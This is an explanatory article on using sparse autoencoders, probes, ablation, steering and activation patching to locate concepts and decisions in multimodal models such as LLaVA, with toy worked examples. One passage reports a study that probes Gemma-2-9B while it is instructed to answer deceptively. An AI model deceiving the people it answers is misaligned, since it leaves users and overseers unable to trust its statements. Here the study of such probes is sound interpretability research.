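# Locating concepts in multimodal models with sparse autoencoders

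## How a sparse autoencoder reads a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, most often images and text, and usually produces text. People use such models to caption photographs and answer questions about pictures, and related models control robots. The network represents what it extracts from a picture as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on those lists after the model is finished. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few reusable parts, called features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "dog" or "left of".

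The method comes from work on text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer, a much smaller network of the kind behind current language models. Researchers who apply the method to images want to know which concepts are present in the model's internal state and which of those concepts the answer depends on. These can differ, because a concept may be easy to detect at one point in the network while the answer forms elsewhere.

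### From a picture to an answer

Most of this research studies LLaVA, an open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, because its design is simple. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps by which version 1.5 processes an image and a question. A user might, for example, give the model a photograph of a kitchen and ask, "What colour is the kettle?"

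The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The encoder's vectors are the wrong size for the language model, so a small adapter converts them. In the original LLaVA the adapter was a single matrix, and later versions use a two-layer network. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the first stage of training, in which the developers freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the adapter, until the language model can reproduce captions from the adapter's output.

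The result is 576 image tokens, which come before the words of the question. Neo and colleagues point out that the adapter's output matches no entry in the model's vocabulary, so we can't find the kettle by looking up which word each image token resembles at the input.

From here on, the language model treats both kinds of token alike. In each layer, an attention step copies information between positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position (the last position of the prompt) by an output matrix. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and "red" gets the highest if the model answers correctly.

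In such a model, each position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. The question comes after the image, so it cannot affect the image tokens. At every layer, their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the kettle or the window. All computation that depends on the question must therefore happen at the text positions, and a feature dictionary that covers only image tokens will miss it.

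Other models represent images differently. Meta's Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens and mixes them with text in one sequence. InstructBLIP compresses the whole image into 32 tokens, so its tokens don't match patches one-to-one.

### The residual stream

At every position the model keeps one running vector. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. For position *i* and layer *l*, Neo and colleagues write

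h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where *a* is the output of the attention step and *f* the output of the feed-forward step. This running vector is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches a course on the subject, credits the idea to an Anthropic article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a LLaVA model with seven billion parameters the vector has 4,096 coordinates. Because layers only ever add, whatever an early layer has written stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

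A single coordinate of the residual stream is unlikely to represent a concept such as "kettle". Nothing in the architecture ties concepts to coordinates. The layers read the stream through matrices that can pick out any direction as easily as an axis, so in theory the axes are arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that in practice the axes are somewhat special, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. This makes some axes unusual, but it doesn't make them correspond to concepts.

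The other reason is that a model needs more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are *nearly* perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were often active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two and tolerated some interference, because two overlapping features seldom appeared together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes each coordinate to carry a little of many concepts.

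Mixed neurons exist in both language and vision models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an older vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is less certain that superposition explains them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, warns that mixed neurons alone do not establish superposition, and that dictionary methods can return tidy features even where there is none. Finding tidy features with a sparse autoencoder is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores information.

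### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let *x* be the residual-stream vector at one position after one layer, with *d* coordinates. The standard sparse autoencoder, in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take over from Bricken and colleagues, has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix *E* has *n* rows, one per feature, with *n* much larger than *d*. It produces *n* numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The resulting list, *z*, contains the activations, which measure how strongly each feature fires on *x*. The decoder matrix *D* has *n* columns, which together form the dictionary. Each column is a feature's direction, a vector in the same space as *x*. The rebuilt vector *x̂* is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation. The offsets *b* and *c* are also learned.

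Training adjusts all of this to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all activations times a constant λ. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every vector, and none of them would have to be meaningful. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so nobody specifies which concepts its features should represent.

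The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, so it pulls every activation below its proper value. Gao and colleagues replace it with a rule called TopK:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. The experimenter sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. In tests on language models, TopK also reconstructed vectors more accurately than ReLU with the same number of active features, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew.

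### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, both offsets are zero and the dictionary has three directions: "red" (1, 0), "round" (0, 1) and "tomato" (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction, and TopK keeps the one feature with the largest dot product.

For x = (1.2, 1.6), the dot products with "red", "round" and "tomato" are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. "Tomato" has the largest, so it activates at 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches x exactly. "Red" at 1.2 plus "round" at 1.6 would also reconstruct x exactly, but that uses two features and has an L1 penalty of 2.8λ, compared with 2λ for "tomato". Both kinds of sparsity therefore favor the single compound feature. The L1 penalty also shrinks its activation. With λ = 0.4 and an activation of *a* on "tomato", the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.4a, which is lowest at a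 = 1.8 rather than at the correct value of 2.

Now take *x* = (1.5, 1.6). The dot products are 1.5, 1.6 and 0.9 + 1.28 = 2.18. "Tomato" again has the largest, so the rebuilt vector is (1.308, 1.744). The error is (0.192, −0.144), with a squared length of 0.0576, or about 1.2% of the squared length of *x*. The only difference between the two inputs is some extra red, which the feature list shows as a slightly stronger tomato. Part of the redness is in the small error, so anyone who reads only the features will miss it.

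### Four numbers that describe a dictionary

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of coordinates, *n*/*d*. It is 1.5 in the toy example. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) gives a range of 2 to over 100 for real dictionaries. Olson, Hinck and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025).

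The average number of active features per token, written L0, varies just as much. Of two dictionaries for models in the LLaVA-NeXT family, one uses about 5 active features per token and the other uses 256. They describe a picture at very different levels of detail, so their feature counts are hardly comparable.

Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired for ten million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features were dead. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This approach is now common. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models, trains 512 inactive features on the remaining error, with a weight of 1/32 in the loss. Olson and colleagues instead phase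 in the sparsity penalty over the first 5% of training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that dead features became more common when very few features could be active at once, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these features did fire, but too rarely for the test to detect, so a feature classified as dead may still represent an unusual visual concept.

Reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². To make it comparable across models, Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the mean vector. A low value doesn't guarantee useful features, because an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per vector could memorise every point. A stricter test replaces *x* with *x̂* inside the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. By a popular measure, which compares this damage with that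 of setting the vector to zero, the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 preserves 98.2% of performance. But GPT-4 with the same dictionary inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so a recovery rate in the high nineties can still mean a substantial loss.

### What changes when the input includes images

The equations stay the same for a multimodal model, but the training data needs more thought. In LLaVA 1.5, one photograph supplies 576 vectors and the question about it perhaps a dozen, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of image tokens. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore balances the two kinds of token. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens also tend to be much longer vectors than text tokens, and squared error gives a vector ten times as long a hundred times the weight. Rescaling every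 vector to length one before training removes that imbalance. Gao and colleagues do this for text, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) does it for image patches.

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, measured the effect of using data without images. For each of three multimodal models, they trained one dictionary on the Pile, a large text collection, and another on Obelics, a collection of web documents with their images in place. The average numbers of active features were as follows.

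| Model | Trained on text only | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

The text-only dictionary fails on Chameleon, where almost 25,000 features fire per token, too many for a meaningful decomposition. Lou and colleagues attribute this to image tokens, which were absent from the dictionary's training data. On LLaVA-NeXT the pattern reverses, and they suggest that the extra active features describe the image tokens. The results on Anole, a variant of Chameleon that can also generate images, show that a reasonable L0 does not mean the features fit. Only 62 features are active, but the text-only dictionary reconstructs Anole's vectors so badly that replacing them with zeros does less harm.

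The kind of text that accompanies the training images also matters, because a dictionary trained on captions is applied to a different distribution when the task is a multiple-choice exam. When Rajaram and colleagues substituted their rebuilt vectors at every position during such exams, accuracy fell to near chance, which they attributed to this mismatch. Substituting them at the image tokens alone reduced accuracy only slightly.

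The choice of layer determines which concepts a dictionary can capture. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough for many concepts to have formed but before the vector is devoted to predicting the next word. Work on multimodal models often uses the middle layers. Some dictionaries described as belonging to a multimodal model are trained on activations from its vision encoder, before the language model has received any input. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such a dictionary cannot show how the language model interprets a visual feature once it enters the residual stream. The objection is fair, because a "kettle" feature in the encoder shows only that the information was available.

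Each image token in LLaVA corresponds to a patch of the image, so a feature's 576 activations can be laid out as a 24-by-24 grid over the photograph. A person can then see whether the feature is active on, say, a kettle or the stove behind it. Olson and colleagues drew such maps for LLaVA 1.5 at the adapter's output and at layer 6 of the language model. The core regions stayed the same and some further patches became active at layer 6, though they present this as a qualitative observation.

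The map could mislead, because every patch vector has already passed through an encoder in which all patches exchange information. The vector over the kettle may not be about the kettle, and earlier work had found patches of plain background that carry information about the whole scene. Neo and colleagues tested where the information about an object sits by ablation, replacing chosen image tokens with an average one. When they replaced the tokens over an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, LLaVA 1.5 omitted the object from 72% of the descriptions that had named it. When they replaced the suspected whole-scene tokens, about three per picture, it omitted the object from 5%. The map is therefore roughly right for small objects in simple photographs. These results don't establish whether it also holds for a relation such as "left of", which belongs to no single patch.

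### How features get their names

A dictionary with 131,072 features is too large to label by hand, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) automated the labeling in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They ran 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT-8B and recorded each feature's activation, averaged over the 576 positions. For each feature, they took the five images with the highest average, blacked out the patches where its activation was low, and asked a larger model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, what the visible parts had in common. The model could also answer that it found no pattern.

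To score each label, Zhang and colleagues shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks" and had an image-segmentation tool outline whatever matched the phrase. The score was the overlap between the outline and the active patches, divided by the total area they covered. The average over a subset of 5,000 features was 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Labels for materials scored highest, at 0.39, and labels for colours lowest, at 0.10. Human experts accepted 75% of the 60 labels they checked, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of a larger set, so GPT-4o seems to be the more lenient judge.

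Lanza and colleagues revised the procedure in 2026. Their labeller also receives the question and answer that came with each image, since a few unmasked patches on a black background provide little information. It proposes a second label from the text tokens on which the feature fires. To score a visual label, they use CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, to check whether the label fits its own five images better than other features' labels do. With CLIP as the scorer, 45% of the new labels ranked first, against 15% of labels made by the older method. But the labeller wrote each label from the same images used to score it, so the scores don't show how well the labels fit new images. The new method also produces far fewer visual labels, about 600 compared with 1,391, so some of the gain may come from leaving the hard cases unlabelled.

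Of the first 5,000 features, 2,291 received a textual label, 470 a visual one and 132 a multimodal one. A feature counts as multimodal if its labels from image and text have a similarity above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, there are 223 multimodal features, and with 0.9 there are 23. The share of concepts that images and text have in common therefore depends largely on the chosen threshold.

A feature's label is weaker evidence of what the feature does than it seems. The top-activating examples are five images out of tens of thousands, all from the extreme end of the feature's range, and the feature may do something else at ordinary strength. A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" scored well because it covered every case where the feature fired, and the scoring barely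 penalized it for the other uses of "stop", where the feature did not fire.

Searching for a feature that matches a concept chosen in advance carries the opposite risk. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and found a feature that also fired on the Brazilian pictures. But its strongest activations across the ImageNet photo collection were on lamps, so they would have mislabeled it a "Brazil" feature if they had stopped at the first check.

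Even an accurate name for a feature describes only when the feature fires. Testing whether the model's answer would change without the feature requires an intervention.

### From flat dictionaries to cascaded ones

Zhang and colleagues presented their November 2024 pipeline as the first automatic interpretation of open-ended features in a multimodal model. It showed that the method worked on open multimodal models using an autoencoder designed for text models, with little adaptation. Researchers have since trained dictionaries on balanced image-text data, labeled features using both images and text, and trained the adapter so that image tokens fit a dictionary learned from text alone.

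An ordinary dictionary is flat. "Truck" and "jeep" are two entries among thousands, with no record that both are vehicles. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level by using a cascade of two autoencoders. The first learns features from the model's vectors. The second trains on the *directions* of those features, the columns of *D*, and learns a smaller dictionary from them. This works because a direction has the same number of coordinates as the vectors it helps to rebuild. In the toy dictionary above, a second-level direction of (0.316, 0.949) has a dot product of 0.949 with both "round" and "tomato" but only 0.316 with "red", so it would group "round" with "tomato" and leave out "red". The two autoencoders train together on the sum of their losses, so the grouping can influence which low-level features form.

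Two older ways to get a hierarchy have drawbacks. The first stacks a second autoencoder on the activations *z*, but Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a code with six active features cannot be preserved through a bottleneck that allows only two. The second, known as Matryoshka, nests dictionaries so that the first few hundred features must reconstruct the vector on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. Because the early features are part of every dictionary, a bad one does harm at every level.

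The cascade scored best in all twelve combinations of three models and four image sets. The score measures how similar the average image embeddings are for the features in a group. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the cascade's mean was 0.778, against 0.584 for Matryoshka and 0.703 for simply clustering the directions after training. The median group on that test scored 1.000, which means that its features fire on practically the same images. Features for different members of a category, such as truck and jeep, should be less similar than that. Perhaps many groups collect near-duplicates of one feature instead, and the score does not distinguish these groups from real categories.

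Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening features and watching the output. They ran 1,000 trials on Qwen3-VL with ten groups of features, using four language models as judges. Strengthening a whole group brought the concept into the model's description 71.0% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the best single feature in the group and 10.6% with no steering. Removing a concept was harder, and the model still mentioned it in most trials. Weakening the whole group worked in 40.1% of them.

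## How to tell where a concept is represented and where a decision is made

Suppose a multimodal model says that a red traffic light in a photograph is green. The model may have failed to extract the colour from the image, or it may have extracted the colour and still answered wrongly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors inside LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using more than 6,000 photographs, they asked the models about an object's colour, material or shape. They estimated that the image tokens held the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

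It therefore helps to distinguish three claims. A concept is *represented* at a layer and position if someone can read it from the vector there. It is *used* if removing or changing it alters the output, or at least the model's preference between two answers. The *place of decision* is the layer and position where swapping the state between two runs swaps their answers, and after which changing the evidence no longer affects the answer. A decision may span several layers and positions.

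### A toy model with two answers

A very small model is enough to show how these claims come apart. It looks at a picture and names a colour. Let c = 1 if the image is blue and c = 0 if it isn't, and let the scores be

score("blue") = 2c

score("yellow") = 3

The constant 3 stands for anything that favours "yellow" whatever the picture shows, such as a habit learned from text. Real models are in a similar position when they are shown photographs of blue bananas. The margin is the score for "blue" minus the score for "yellow", or 2c − 3. For a blue image, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model answers "yellow".

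### Reading a concept from the vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one internal vector as its input. To build one for blueness, an experimenter runs labelled pictures through the model and saves each picture's vector *h* at one layer and position. Training then finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that w·h + b is positive for blue pictures and negative for the others. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new pictures. In the toy model, a probe reads c perfectly, yet the model still answers "yellow". The probe therefore supports the claim that blueness is represented at that layer and position, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer.

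High probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model represents a concept. The probe may respond to something that goes along with the concept, such as sky in the case of blue, or it may have enough free weights to memorise its training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control for memorising, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on real ones. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the concept is absent either, because the model may store it in a form that no linear probe can read. A more complex probe might find it, but a sufficiently complex one can also construct the concept out of noise.

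The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to the vector at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. At the answer position, this gives a provisional answer for each layer. The top word at layer 10 may be replaced by another by the end, as *PatchLens* (2026) warns, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top word. In some models, the logit lens also gives unreadable output at early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in a text model with 2.7 billion parameters, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. A "tuned lens", which learns a small correction for each layer, did produce readable predictions there. Both lenses support claims about what a layer represents, but they don't show where the decision is made, because later layers can still change a provisional answer.

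Veikherman and colleagues applied the logit lens to image tokens. For a yellow car, they used the tokens that cover the car to compute the fraction of other colour words that ranked below "yellow" at each layer. A small classifier then combined these fractions into a yes or no. A second, similar probe tested whether the tokens represented a car, and they counted the evidence as present only if both results were yes. Because probes make mistakes, they also derived bounds from altered images in which the object is easier or harder to see. The lower bounds are 77.5% of errors for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the altered images are a conservative stand-in for evidence that is truly present or missing.

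The word "unused" in their title would also cover evidence that was used but outweighed, as in the toy model's mistake on a blue picture, where c contributes to the score but loses to a larger number. A probe can't distinguish such evidence from evidence that had no effect on the score. Veikherman and colleagues did try one intervention, increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, so at least some of the evidence was usable.

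### Removing a feature

To find out whether a concept is used, one can remove it and watch the output. With a sparse autoencoder this takes four steps: encode the vector *x*, set the chosen feature's activation to zero, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. The last step is easy to forget. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the relation between *x* and the rebuilt vector x̂ as

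x = x̂ + e

where *e* is the error. If feature *j* has activation zⱼ and direction Dⱼ, the edited vector is

x′ = (x̂ − zⱼDⱼ) + e = x − zⱼDⱼ

With the error restored, the edit subtracts the feature's own contribution and changes nothing else.

The tomato dictionary from the previous section shows what happens otherwise. For x = (1.5, 1.6), only "tomato" is active, and the rebuilt vector is (1.308, 1.744). Ablating "red" should do nothing, because that feature is inactive on this input. But if the edit stops after decoding, the model receives (1.308, 1.744) instead of (1.5, 1.6), and the experimenter may wrongly attribute any change in the answer to "red". The effect can be large. In Rajaram and colleagues' exams, rebuilt vectors alone reduced accuracy to near chance.

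Ablating c in the toy model lowers the score for "blue" from 2 to 0 and the margin from −1 to −3, but the answer remains "yellow". Counting only changed answers would suggest that c does nothing, while the drop in the margin shows that the model uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring a difference between scores because several components often contribute and none changes the answer on its own. They also caution that damage that flattens all the scores reduces the wrong answer's lead, so the margin can improve without any specific effect. Checking the two scores separately guards against this.

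If the margin doesn't move either, the model may still be using the concept, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that take over when the usual one fails, and one study found that they compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation is therefore better at showing that a model uses a concept than at showing that it doesn't.

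### Pushing a feature up

Steering a feature means raising its activation or adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream. In the toy model, setting c to 2 gives "blue" a score of 4 and makes the margin +1, so the answer changes to "blue". This shows that there is a path from c to the answer and that a strong enough signal would change the answer.

Steering doesn't establish that such a signal ever occurs. No picture gives the toy model c = 2, so the model never answers "blue" without steering. Steering is therefore weaker evidence of what the model ordinarily uses than ablation, which removes something the model had computed. The two methods work best together. Here, ablation shows that c affects the answer, and steering shows how much c would have to increase for the model to answer "blue".

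A direction can also be readable but have little influence on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested how text models represent the broader category a term belongs to. This relation was linearly readable in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often had only a weak influence on the predicted words.

### Swapping states between two runs

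Activation patching copies part of one run into another. The experimenter first runs the model on a donor input and saves its vectors. The model then runs on a receiver input, and at a chosen layer and position the experimenter overwrites the receiver's vector with the donor's. The remaining layers continue from there. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the swap matters. With *m* for the margin, the share of the difference that a patch carries over is

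share = (m_patched − m_receiver) / (m_donor − m_receiver)

which is the measure that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses to study how language models count letters. A share of 0 means that nothing moved, and 1 means that the receiver has taken on the donor's preference in full.

The donor must lead to a different answer from the receiver's. A blue picture and a red picture don't work for the toy model, because it answers "yellow" to both. Swapping even the entire state between them wouldn't change the answer, so no place on the map would appear to matter. If the two margins were also equal, the formula would divide by zero. The inputs should otherwise be as similar as possible, because patching finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the receiver is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is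 in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language. For a colour question, a good pair has the same object and wording and differs only in colour.

No ordinary picture makes the toy model answer "blue", so the donor is the steered run, with c = 2 and a margin of +1. The receiver is the run on an ordinary blue picture, with c = 1. The model also needs several layers, so we assume that layer 10 copies c from the image tokens to the answer position and that later layers compute the scores from that copy.

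| What the receiver gets from the donor | Margin | Share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | yellow |
| Image tokens, before layer 10 | +1 | 1 | blue |
| Answer position, before layer 10 | −1 | 0 | yellow |
| Image tokens, after layer 10 | −1 | 0 | yellow |
| Answer position, after layer 10 | +1 | 1 | blue |

After layer 10, a probe would still read c perfectly from the image tokens, but editing those tokens does not change the answer. The decision is made at the answer position just after layer 10. Swapping the image tokens before layer 10 also swaps the answers, but so would swapping the pictures themselves, so the definition also requires that changing the evidence no longer affects the answer.

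Real models usually spread a decision over more layers than this. Suppose layer 10 copies half of c and layer 14 copies the other half. If we replace the receiver's image tokens with the donor's between those layers, the answer position ends up with 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The score for "blue" is then 3, the margin is 0 and the share is 0.5. Replacing the answer position at the same point also gives a share of 0.5. Neither position alone determines the answer at that point, so the decision runs from layer 10 to layer 14.

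Copying a state from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one won't recover it, but corrupting either will break it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect. An experiment that copies in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and of altered input can also change the findings.

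### An image model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and activation patching on a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles on a white grid. The model's final count comes from CLS, an extra position that doesn't correspond to any patch of the image. The basic experiment uses a pair of images: one with two shapes, and a copy with one of the shapes erased.

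In the early layers, pasting in the vectors of the missing shape changed the count from one to two, as expected. Surprisingly, Huang and Chang found that in the middle layers, pasting in the two-shape run's vectors for the shape that appears in *both* images also changed the count to two. Those vectors must have carried something about the total, yet linear probes read the total from them poorly. In the last layers, the probes read it from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but pasting had no effect. For CLS, the probes passed 90% by the middle layers, but swapping its vector changed the answer only in the last layers.

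So a probe can find a concept where the model no longer uses it, and can nearly miss information that the model does use. The second claim is less certain because the probes had about 750 training images for vectors with 768 coordinates, so their poor scores in the middle layers may partly reflect too little data. The patching pattern held across 20 image pairs, but with three or four shapes the count after patching was often below the true total. This pattern also comes from a single network trained on artificial pictures.

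### Controls

When an intervention changes a model's answer, the cause may be the concept or general damage to the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show why the choice of comparison matters. They used a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the vectors of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a text model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

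The random features matched the tested features in number but not in activity. Most features are inactive on any given input, and by the equation above, removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A rate of 1% is therefore easy to exceed. A fairer control would use random features that fire as often and as strongly as the tested ones.

A good control should also move the vector as far as removing the feature does, but in an unrelated direction. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the removed features accounted for 5.7% of the vector's length on average. That rules out gross damage, but it doesn't show that the comparison groups received edits of equal size.

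Unrelated tasks can be used to test whether an edit affects only the target concept. Removing "blue", for example, should not affect the model's ability to count objects. Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still always answered "True" or "False", but this shows only that the format of the answer survived. RAVEL, a benchmark for text models, is stricter: an edit that changes Paris's country from France to Japan should leave other facts about Paris, such as its continent, unchanged.

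Finally, the experimenter should choose features on one set of data and test them on another. When Tiwari and colleagues did this, with 28 features in each group, the flip rates were 12.2% for features on both lists, 8.5% for those ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. The order is the same, but the gap is much narrower than 27% against 6%. The features on both lists unsurprisingly did best, since the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful result is that a feature's match with the probe was a weak predictor of its effect.

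### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A feature that passes all these tests may still affect the output in a way that its name doesn't suggest. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, a text model. It uses three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

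They distinguish value-like features from pointer-like features. A value-like feature corresponds to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature corresponds to an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find pointer-like features, they wrote 50,000 prompts for each of four tasks and kept the features that were active on at least 90% of them, across nearly all variants of the prompt. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder. To find value-like features, they used RAVEL to search for small sets of features that could change the country the model assigns to a city.

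Next they removed each pointer-like set at the last position of the prompt, keeping the reconstruction error restored. For comparison, they ran 20 controls, each removing the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. The intact model answered every test prompt correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The results below are for the TopK autoencoder.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Average with matched random features |
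|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated random sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word after a few examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The targeted removal did more harm than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, with losses of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. This shows that the model uses these sets, but not that every feature in them is necessary.

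In the second part of the study, Hoang and colleagues measured each feature's effect on the output by removing it in up to 64 contexts and recording the change in every word's score. They compared the rebuilt vector with and without the feature, so the reconstruction error was missing from both sides of the comparison. If a feature worked like a fixed steering direction, removing it would shift the scores the same way each time. This happened for only 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data. Between 14% and 36% of value-like features, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that varied within a few directions.

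The pointer-like result makes sense, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different words more likely each time. This result also comes partly from the selection criteria, which required features to stay active while the correct answer changed. The value-like result is a bigger problem for steering, because we might expect a feature that belongs to a single fact to push in a single direction.

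The experiments cover one layer of one small text model, and many of the effects had no clear pattern. In a multimodal model, a comparable feature might fire on every colour question and support "blue" for one picture and "red" for the next. Its top examples would suggest a name like "colour question", which would be accurate but not predict the answer.

### Concepts across depth

All these tests require a choice of layer, and a common habit is to take the one where a probe works best. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that this treats a gradual process as a single event. The paper follows seven concepts, among them negation and credibility, through 35 text models. At each layer it compares sentences that express a concept with sentences that don't, and calculates

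S = (distance between the two groups' average vectors) / (typical spread within the groups)

A high S means the groups are far apart relative to their spread. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the curve for credibility has a small peak at layer 9 and its highest peak at layer 45. Henry counts an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model.

That number depends on the settings. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the minimum height of a peak from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total across the seven concepts from 7 regions to 10. The software also assigns every layer to some region, so the existence of a "zone" is not a finding. A single language model wrote all the example sentences. Still, it seems safe to say that the curve often has more than one peak, and therefore that the best layer for a probe is only one of several places where the concept is represented.

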